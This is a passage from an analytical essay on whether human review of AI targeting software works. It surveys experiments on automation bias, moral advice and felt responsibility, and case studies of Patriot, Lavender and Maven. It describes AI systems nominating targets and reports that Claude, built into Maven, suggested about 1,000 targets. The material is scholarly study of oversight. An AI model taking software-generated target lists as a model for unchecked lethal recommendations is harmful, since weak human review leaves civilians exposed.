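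### Soldiers who distrust the software

A larger military experiment also found little sign of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. In a second experiment, more detailed information closed this gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for repeating the claim that officers will defer to AI without testing that claim, but he also warns against relying too much on a single study.

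He is right that the evidence does not show deference is inevitable. But a comparison between sources measures how willing people are to rely on software, not how well they catch its mistakes.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and other researchers in Australia put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on patrol, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. They could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

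Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees relied on their own judgment, which was sometimes bad. In one set of clips, they made the wrong decision more often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means that they shot people who posed no threat. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the labels.

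The Australian trainees may have ignored the labels because they could see the stranger for themselves, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the reason may be a warning they gave the trainees that labels might be wrong. That seems less likely, because Holbrook's participants got a similar warning about the robot and most followed it anyway. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. If seeing the stranger did make the difference, an officer with clear live video may be quite hard to mislead about what it shows, but may defer to a confidence score when the picture is blurred.

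*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. But asking officers how much they trust AI is not a good substitute for testing whether bad advice misleads them. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a scale of general trust in AI, yet bad advice misled them less than half as often.

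None of these experiments measured errors of omission. Each showed people a single picture, aircraft, strike or stranger and asked for a decision about it. An officer who examines a nominated building that closely may still miss what the software leaves unmarked, and the older cockpit studies are more relevant to that risk than the newer military ones. The experiments that used bad advice also gave it very often, and in the aircraft test the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for three weeks is therefore probably less likely to notice its next mistake than any of these participants were.

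### Advice about right and wrong

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 1,269 participants whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice that they believed came either from ChatGPT or from a human "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then said it was right.

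| Adviser | Reasons given? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The two shares differ by at least 43 percentage points in every row. Since the researchers assigned the advice at random, this suggests that at least four in ten people would have given the opposite answer if they had read the opposite advice. Participants credited ChatGPT with less moral authority than the human adviser but still followed its advice. Krügel and his colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome advice from any source if it relieves them of the dilemma.

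Other experiments have found that human and AI advisers have similar influence. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, tested 1,572 people and found that AI advice to break ethical rules for profit corrupted them as strongly as human advice did, even when they knew its source. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found that people rated GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas about as useful as those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist.

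These participants had not worked with the machine before, whereas an officer works with the same system for months. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an officer's situation. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about six million people, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million.

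After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up back at their first choice.

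Many cadets refused the first advice outright, and one who partly followed it wrote that killing only civilians "would make me a monster". The second advice may therefore have brought some cadets back to what they had believed all along. Or cadets may simply have agreed with whichever advice came last. Tossell and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order and none went without advice. Almost half of the cadets had changed their answers after the first advice, but statements that they were just following their assistant never made up more than 8 per cent of the written explanations. Most cadets gave reasons, such as the number of lives saved or that soldiers had signed up to fight. Those reasons may have persuaded them, or they may have come up with the reasons after changing their minds.

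### Whether two are better than one

If people sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, a human and a machine together could do worse than one of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This does not mean that people would have done better without the machine, because in many experiments the machine was the better of the two.

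The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Presumably people in the first case knew enough to tell good advice from bad, and those in the second did not.

This is a problem for the usual defence of human review, because armed forces have most reason to buy software for tasks it does better than people. If a model recognises rocket launchers better than any analyst does, the average result suggests that a reviewer who can overrule it will make identification slightly worse. The same reviewer may still recognise a funeral better than the software does, so an army could gain more by asking her about the crowd in the street than by asking her to confirm the launcher. However, the experiments cover many kinds of task, so their average is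 a weak guide to what would happen in any particular headquarters.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, as these policies require. He adds that the policies make matters worse, because officials who believe a human will catch the errors have less reason to examine the algorithm itself. They can adopt a flawed system and avoid answering for the harm it does.

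Green was writing about civilian government, and later military experiments suggest that the first part of his argument is too sweeping. Cadets who could check an aircraft's shape usually did not defer to wrong advice. The second part can hold even if people catch some mistakes, because it requires only that officials rely on oversight without having measured it. An army that cites human approval as a reason to accept less accurate software should know what share of the software's mistakes its own officers catch in their actual working conditions. The West Point results do not establish that share for a tired cell on a night shift.

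### Remedies

The most popular proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing this, along with a system that gives advice only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who used such measures to reduce over-reliance on AI in a healthy meal-planning task.

Holbrook's participants, the people in the aircraft tests and Tossell's cadets all committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Holbrook's participants still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. His experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, and such a group might have done even worse. But deciding first is clearly not enough for someone with little basis for her decision. It may do more for an officer who has spent five minutes with her own video. It also produces a record of what she thought beforehand, so if the truth about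 a building later emerges, her commanders can see whether the software corrected or misled her.

Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, giving people more information about the basis for a software recommendation made them more willing to accept it. The abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful, but accepting more recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

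Honest information about testing is a more modest remedy, and the cadets' results give some reason to expect it to work for trained people. The cadets relied more on advisers that had been extensively tested, as they should. But the information would have to be specific, because "extensively tested" is little use to an officer who needs to know whether anyone has tested the system at dusk in the kind of town where it will be used.

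### Careless agency and defeated agency

A biased decision still belongs to the person who makes it, as does a bad decision made out of vanity, haste or prejudice. Being swayed by advice doesn't remove moral agency either. Human advisers swayed the participants in these experiments about as much as machines did, and if that were enough to remove moral agency, few commanders with a trusted chief of staff would have it.

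It matters more whether the person could have noticed that the advice was wrong. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, a cadet who switched to the wrong answer could have seen that it was wrong. He is like a driver looking down at his phone, who is responsible for not watching the road because he would have reacted to it if he had looked. An officer who approves a strike without glancing at a clear picture of a playground is also responsible, because she still has her agency and has used it carelessly.

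In the harder rounds, one of the features that distinguished the aircraft was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. A participant could decide only whether to trust the adviser. She may have to answer for that decision if, for example, she knew the system was still in testing, but she did not judge the aircraft herself. Likewise, an officer whose file contains nothing that could show a nomination is wrong can decide only whether to trust the machine. In both cases, the arrangement took away the person's ability to make the underlying judgment before she deferred to the machine.

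Moral advice is different again because the people who read about the bridge had all the relevant facts. Those who simply accepted the advice gave up a judgment they could have made themselves. An officer does the same when they know who lives next door but let a program decide whether those people's deaths are acceptable.

Habit is the hardest case. An officer may stop looking at the pictures after three weeks in which every nomination was right. If a colleague's question would make her look again, she can still respond to reasons but is neglecting to. If commanders know from tests that two thirds of their reviewers stop looking by the third week, her lapse was predictable, and the commanders who kept her on the task are at fault too. This does not excuse her, since most reviewers can be at fault at once.

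People who appear to show automation bias are sometimes just following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's standard procedures might instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A headquarters with such procedures would have the same low rate of overrides as one full of complacent officers, but retraining its officers would not help, because they would be doing what their commanders had told them to do.

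## What supervising does to the supervisor

An officer can be responsible for a strike and feel nothing, or feel responsible for deaths she could not have prevented. Her feelings are therefore poor evidence of what she deserves, but they may affect how carefully she looks at the next target nomination. Psychologists have begun to measure how a machine's help with a decision affects these feelings. Years of supervising may also affect how well a person judges, but that is much harder to measure.

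### Why the feeling matters

A feeling of detachment does not excuse anyone. If it did, callous officers would bear less responsibility than conscientious ones. But an officer who regards a decision as her own has more of a motive to look at the picture again or telephone the patrol than one who thinks the decision belongs to the software or to the general who bought it.

The feeling may also be part of what makes someone a moral agent. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person take responsibility for how she decides suggests this. *When Doctors and AI Interact* argues that a moral agent needs both the freedom to deliberate and a "feeling of freedom", an awareness that she can decide and that the decision is hers. The paper uses this to explain why machines are not moral agents, but a supervisor could also lose this awareness.

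The requirement would be too strict as a test of single decisions. A driver on a familiar road feels very little about each turn of the wheel, but he is still responsible if he hits someone. The requirement is more plausible as a claim about a person's general outlook. An officer who has stopped thinking of her approvals as decisions can still understand moral reasons, but she no longer sees any occasion to use that ability at work.

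### One button or six

Faas and colleagues describe a dilemma for people who design human oversight. Software can make a supervised system safer by preventing the supervisor from choosing a dangerous action. But organisations often employ a supervisor so that someone is responsible, and the more the software restricts her choices, the less the outcome depends on her.

To find out how such restrictions affect people's sense of responsibility, the researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone in flight. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other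 groups, software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the right action was among those left.

In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They also rated the responsibility of the system and its developer.

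People with only one selectable action made better and faster decisions in the first nine flights than any other group. They also felt less responsible for the crash, saw themselves as less of a cause of it, and felt they knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ detectably in accuracy or felt responsibility. Two options therefore preserved felt responsibility about as well as six, though with roughly 70 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

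Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing options improved decisions only when it left no meaningful choice. The researchers therefore question whether to require human oversight where safety features undermine the supervisor's responsibility and her involvement adds little.

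Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of 2,800 decisions. The paper reports 44 such rejections, although its figures for the four groups add up to 50. Faas and colleagues think these rejections were rare because rejecting everything could not save the drone, which made it a pseudo-choice. Even so, the group with only one action rejected it 22 times, twice as often as any other group rejected all of theirs.

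Nobody could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, so people with six buttons had no more control over it than people with one. They still felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another button might have worked. A headquarters could therefore make its officers feel responsible for a strike by offering them two ways to carry it out, even if the choice made no difference to the outcome.

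An officer who can only approve or reject a single nomination may feel more responsible than the participants with one button did. Her position resembles theirs, but she can save a building by rejecting a nomination, whereas rejecting the last remaining action did nothing for the drone. The experiment did not include a choice like hers.

All four groups held the developer about equally responsible, so the responsibility that people disclaimed did not pass to the developer either. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change between groups but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and Faas and colleagues infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. That may read too much into the answers, since people also say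 that ice was responsible for a crash when they mean only that it caused the crash. The participants' ratings of themselves could be ambiguous in the same way.

The researchers also acknowledge that the crash had no real consequences, that few participants were likely to have flown a drone, and that the questionnaire didn't ask about the organisation that employed the supervisor. An officer may also feel differently after a strike than a participant did after losing a simulated parcel.

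### Cadets who felt less responsible

Experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy more closely resemble tactical assistance. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets acted as drone operators looking at a simulated radar display. In the difficult trials, an enemy would kill five allied soldiers if the cadet did nothing. An attack would kill the enemy but had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of also killing 10, 20 or 30 allies.

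The cadets had three levels of help. At the lowest, the software outlined the danger zone around the enemy. At the second, it added a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest, it showed the outline and recommended whether to attack. It chose the option with the lower expected losses, but nobody told the cadets how it worked this out. For example, it recommended attacking if 30 allies each faced a 10 per cent risk, because the expected loss was three soldiers, fewer than the five expected from not attacking.

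After working at each level, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the outline alone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Both kinds of additional help lowered the ratings significantly, though the difference between the two narrowly missed significance. This complicates Villar's proposal to separate software that displays information from software that generates targets, because the cadets felt less responsible with the risk scale even though it recommended nothing.

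The cadets' decisions changed much less than their feelings. They attacked in about 54 per cent of the difficult trials, and the level of help made no significant difference to that rate. Across all trials, they chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94 per cent of the time with the outline, 93 per cent with the risk scale and 96 per cent with the recommendation. Only the difference between the last two was significant. So feeling less responsible did not obviously make the cadets decide worse. Salatino and colleagues suspect that cadets could work out the expected losses themselves, so the task may have been too easy to show such an effect. It also put only allied soldiers at risk, so it could not show whether the cadets would have become less careful with civilians.

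The researchers also tested the cadets' sense of agency, which is more basic than their opinion of their own responsibility. Psychologists use the term for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world, as *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* explains. They often measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the interval between one's own voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In the Belgian experiment, a tone sounded a fraction of a second after each cadet confirmed a decision, and the cadet estimated the delay. If the software had weakened the sense of agency, the estimates should have grown longer as the level of help rose, but they did not.

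The cadets therefore seem to have experienced the button press as their own act while judging themselves less responsible for the decision. That judgment may have been partly correct, because a cadet who follows a recommendation without knowing the formula behind it contributes less to the decision than one who does the calculation. The lower ratings could reflect an honest view of who did the work and don't necessarily mean that the cadets cared less.

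Orders, unlike the software's help, affect the time estimates. In *Only giving orders?*, people who freely chose whether to harm someone gave shorter estimates than people who obeyed coercive orders, which suggests that obeying weakened the sense of agency. The status of the person giving the orders made no difference. If commanders expect officers to follow the software, as Simpson's duty to comply would require, its advice may come to affect officers as orders do, but the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

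A later experiment added time pressure and risks to civilians. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers, who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with AI advice. On the same scale from −100 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at an average of 75 without the AI and 69 with it. The average was 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. In the morally difficult trials, the shorter limit lowered the average from 74 to 70.

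These changes are small, and the paper reports that neither the AI nor the time limit significantly affected how often participants attacked. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste makes people rely too much on machines. But someone can feel less responsible for a hurried decision because she had no time to think, whether or not she relied on the advice.

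People can also keep their sense of agency while a machine influences them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with participants who had received moral suggestions from an AI. Those whose AI gave its reasoning described the AI as a guide to the "correct" answer, but did not feel that they had given up their agency by following it. If an army surveyed its officers and they all felt fully in charge, it would learn little about how much the software influenced them.

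### Treating the machine as a teammate

Hurley objected to the phrase "human–machine teaming". *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) gives psychological reasons to expect soldiers to think of machines as teammates anyway. People understand other people better than they understand machines, so they explain a puzzling machine by giving it intentions. They do this more when they badly need to predict what it will do, and when they lack human company. A soldier who depends on opaque software in a dangerous and isolated place meets all three conditions. Designers add to the effect by giving machines human traits so that people will trust and accept them.

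Johnson argues that people feel less responsible for the results of tasks they share with human-like machines, and that they use the machines as scapegoats when something goes wrong. They may also put in less effort, as members of human teams do when they expect someone else to do the work. An officer who thinks of the software as a careful colleague may assume it has already considered the people living nearby, when it has only compared the building with pictures of command posts.

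Johnson admits that much of his discussion is speculative. He relies mainly on studies of civilians, and describes the claims about the dangers of humanising machines in war as mostly anecdotal. Tossell and colleagues provide a more direct test, because most of the cadets they studied had a robot assistant. Many did not come to regard the robot as a moral colleague. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another said it was useful for intelligence but he did not particularly trust its advice. Cadets with a human assistant could be just as dismissive, and one called his assistant an idiot, but none doubted that the assistant was capable of moral reasoning.

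Yet about half of the cadets in each group changed their answer after the first advice. A robot can evidently influence people who deny that it understands morality. Armed forces that teach officers that the software is only a tool may therefore be telling them something they already believe, without making them harder to sway.

A machine can also relieve someone's conscience without having a face or a voice. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less and tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, which makes it less convincing that transfers were smaller simply because selfish people chose the AI more often. The study suggests that the more caring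 participants had more guilt to avoid. By the same reasoning, a conscientious officer might be more tempted than a callous one to let the software share responsibility for a doubtful strike.

An officer who excuses herself on the grounds that the machine chose the target cannot count on others to agree. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people judged an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it.

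### Moral injury

Some supervisors feel too much responsibility. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, describes moral injury as the psychological harm soldiers suffer when they feel that their conduct in war has compromised them ethically. She treats it as the opposite of moral disengagement, a lack of felt responsibility. Engaged operators fall between the two and feel a degree of responsibility that fits what they did.

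Devitt thinks supervising AI could injure people in two ways. Some operators watch a target so closely that they become emotionally attached to him and find that killing him violates their moral beliefs. Others take the blame for a failure they could barely control and become what researchers call moral crumple zones. Devitt argues that taking this blame can be a moral injury too.

Suppose the officer learns that a family died in the basement of the building she approved. Nothing in her file could have revealed them. Her commanders have always told her that the software only advises and the decision is hers. If she believes this, she will probably conclude that she killed the family through her own bad judgment, when she had very little to judge. The tool model, which was supposed to protect her moral agency, would then make her injury worse.

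That would not mean she should feel nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from a bystander, and we would think less of him if he shrugged and said it wasn't his fault. Williams called what the driver feels agent-regret. The officer might reasonably feel it too, because her approval helped cause the deaths. But guilt for careless judgment would be misplaced if she had been careful. To tell the two apart, she would need an honest account of what she could have known that evening, which neither "the decision was yours" nor "the machine made a mistake" provides.

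Nobody knows how common such injuries are among people who review AI nominations. The nearest evidence comes from crews who fly armed drones. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6 per cent of drone pilots. She also cites research in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of conventional aircraft, while Johnson cites work that found similar levels in the two groups. Devitt stresses that most drone pilots suffer neither moral injury nor post-traumatic stress disorder.

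These crews may watch one person for a long time and then see him die, while an officer who approves a building as a target every 72 seconds may never see anyone. She is probably more at risk of disengagement than of psychological injury, though that could change if an inquiry later shows her photographs of the people inside.

Devitt suggests that AI could protect operators by spreading disturbing material across a team or by limiting how much of it they see, for example when they assess the damage after a strike. This might spare them suffering. But pictures taken after a strike are often an officer's only chance to learn that she was wrong. Before a strike, an upsetting picture may show a child in the courtyard, and software that hid it for her comfort would also hide her reason to refuse the strike.

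She also proposes that researchers interview operators about each stage of a decision, asking when they felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when they felt capable of deciding. An army could compare these answers with what the operators had been able to see and change. Someone who felt fully responsible at a stage where she had no influence might feel guilt she didn't deserve. Commanders would also have reason to worry about an operator who felt no responsibility at a stage where only she could have stopped the strike.

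### The argument from lost practice

According to the moral deskilling argument, a supervisor who has little chance to use her moral judgment may gradually lose the ability to judge. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied this idea to armed forces in 2013. She argued that people could lose moral skills in a similar way to machinists, who lost their craft when factories automated their work. Soldiers need practice to notice that something is wrong or to judge when a rule does not fit a case. If machines take over the decisions that give them this practice, fewer soldiers will learn these skills well.

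In *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), Schwarz adds that working with machines can change a person's idea of good judgment. She draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote in the 1950s about "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being slower and less perfectible than the things they make. People who feel this way start to measure themselves by the machine's standards. Schwarz argues that soldiers who work inside digital systems come to reason about ethics in terms of speed and optimisation, and neglect whatever the system cannot turn into data.

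On this view, an officer could stay busy and still lose her moral skill. She might approve or reject hundreds of nominated targets a week and become excellent at estimating how many people each strike would kill. But she might also come to see an hour of hesitation over one house as a failure, and stop asking whether the campaign should be attacking houses at all.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to commanders in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They start from Aristotle's distinction between technical skill, which follows fixed rules, and practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts. Ringquist and Thompson infer that habits of deference form character as surely as habits of independent judgment do.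 A commander who regularly lets software deliberate for her is training herself not to deliberate, even if the software gives better answers than she would.

They do not want commanders to avoid AI, because a commander who ignored a tool that improved her decisions would lack prudence, which is also a virtue. They recommend that officers learn staff work with and without AI, partly because the software may not be available in battle, and practice resisting overreliance as part of their training.

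They are less convincing when they suggest that the temptation to accept a quick recommendation is a case of weakness of will, another Aristotelian idea. A weak-willed person usually knows that she ought to do something else. That describes an officer who believes she should check the picture but approves the strike because she wants to go to bed, not one who sincerely believes that the software is more reliable than she is. The second officer may lose more practice than the first, because she has no guilty conscience to stop her.

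The comparison with Aristotle also leaves open what counts as practice. A commander in an earlier war might have decided on a few strikes a month, whereas an officer who reviews nominations may decide on more in an hour. She could become more skilled than he was if she considers each one properly, but if she only looks at the score, she gets no practice in judging strikes. People also learn by finding out when they were wrong, so an officer who never hears who was in the building can repeat the same error for years, with or without AI.

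Even if the argument is right, it does not show that supervisors stop being moral agents. The threshold for moral agency is modest, and a commander with poor practical wisdom is well above it. She can still be responsible for a bad decision, though the army that let her skills decay would share the fault. The loss of skill would matter most when the software was wrong or unavailable.

### Replies, and what nobody has measured

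One reply is that officers defer to machines less than the argument assumes, as the experiments with West Point cadets, Israeli personnel and Australian trainees all suggest. People who keep making up their own minds are presumably still practising their judgement.

These results weaken the argument but do not refute it. Each experiment tested people briefly, whereas deskilling would take years. Deskilling can also happen without anyone accepting bad advice. An officer whose software is nearly always right could correctly agree with it every day and gradually stop forming her own view. Nobody would notice from her decisions until the software failed.

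Another reply is that AI can train judgment. Vallor herself wrote in 2015 about moral "upskilling" as well as deskilling. A program could present an officer with a thousand invented cases, vary one detail at a time, and ask her to explain why a strike that was acceptable with three neighbours at risk is still acceptable with nine. Few human instructors have time for this. The program could also argue against her choice. After hearing both of their assistant's opposing recommendations, about a third of Tossell's cadets chose an option that protected civilians more than their first choice, while only one moved the other way. But the last recommendation favoured civilians, so this doesn't show that the cadets had become better at moral reasoning.

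Training of this kind would also have to compete with an officer's daily work. She might spend an afternoon each month defending her reasons to a program, and the rest of the month approving nominations in 72 seconds each. If Aristotle is right about habit, the approvals will probably shape her more.

Salatino and colleagues cite studies from 2016 and 2020 as evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation. But losing a technical skill is different from losing the ability to recognise a moral reason, and the case for moral deskilling still rests on argument rather than measurement. Schwarz argues from Anders's philosophy, and Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle. Ringquist and Thompson also discuss the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza, but they expressly decline to judge whether the army's leaders lost any moral skill.

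In principle, researchers could test this by following two groups of similar officers for several years, one reviewing AI nominations and the other selecting targets with human staff. Each year, both groups would assess the same cases without any software. The researchers could record whether an officer noticed the ambulance parked behind the building, asked who lived next door, or wanted to know why the strike had to happen that night. They could not simply mark the verdicts right or wrong, because officers might reasonably disagree about whether three deaths were excessive.

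## Supervised targeting in actual wars

No researcher has followed reviewing officers over a period of years, but armed forces have already fought wars in which machines proposed targets and people approved them. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Israel's war in Gaza and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026 each left some record of what those people saw and did. The records are uneven. An official panel examined the Iraq case, but much of what outsiders know about Gaza comes from anonymous officers. As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the bombing of a school during the Iran campaign.

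### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. Because it fires its own missiles, it is not strictly a decision support system, and its crews were closer to being on the loop than in it. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

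The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". The panel thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

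Because of this ratio, even a very accurate machine could be dangerous. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 batteries watching the sky could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two shootdowns was a tiny error rate. But Patriot engaged only nine missiles and these two aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 per cent. An operator would have been right to believe that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, even though nearly one in five of its targets was friendly.

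The crews also had little independent evidence. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, but the Defense Science Board found that this equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied one battery, reported in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the display sometimes showed incoming missiles that did not exist and at other times marked American aircraft as missiles.

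The army also had not prepared the crews to doubt what they saw. In a briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied". The officers lost these technical skills because of the choice of training, not necessarily because of the automation.

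The crews trusted the software because the army had taught them to, so it would be misleading to attribute the shootdowns to automation bias alone. They could presumably have held fire, but they saw no good reason to on the screen and had little chance of finding one elsewhere. The panel's public summary does not give the time they had to decide or the number of engagements they refused.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the army's own laboratory had already criticised "undisciplined automation" and urged the army to reconsider how expert its crews needed to be. The board did not think Patriot had failed overall. It judged that eight of the nine missile interceptions had succeeded and the ninth probably had. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

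Accounts differ on how often the Patriot system hit its own side. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* counts three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. The Defense Science Board also lists three incidents, but in one of them an American aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The panel conceded that it often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

### Lavender in Gaza

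Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people as suspected militants. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the original account, appeared in the magazine +972 on 3 April 2024 and relied on Israeli intelligence officers as sources. According to the summary in Fortune (2024), the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list contained as many as 37,000 names at one point.

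The officers described very little review. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces the passage that has been central to the debate. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

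The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them but hardly anyone else. Fortune notes that the data behind the program included some civil defence workers. The 20-second check would not exclude a male rescue worker whose habits resembled a militant's.

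Two related systems affected who died alongside the person marked. Habsora, which +972 reported on in 2023, identifies buildings to bomb, and one former officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Where's Daddy? monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An officer could therefore identify a militant correctly and still authorise the bombing of a house with children inside.

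The Israeli military disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Fortune could not verify the anonymous officers' accounts, which may also describe some units and some weeks better than others.

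Yet the two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. A human can approve every name on an advisory list in 20 seconds each. The military's reply describes the officer's place in the loop, while the officers were describing the quality of the review. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what reviewers usually opened before approving a name and how many names they struck off. Neither +972's sources nor the military's reply, as these outlets relay them, gives a refusal rate.

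### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

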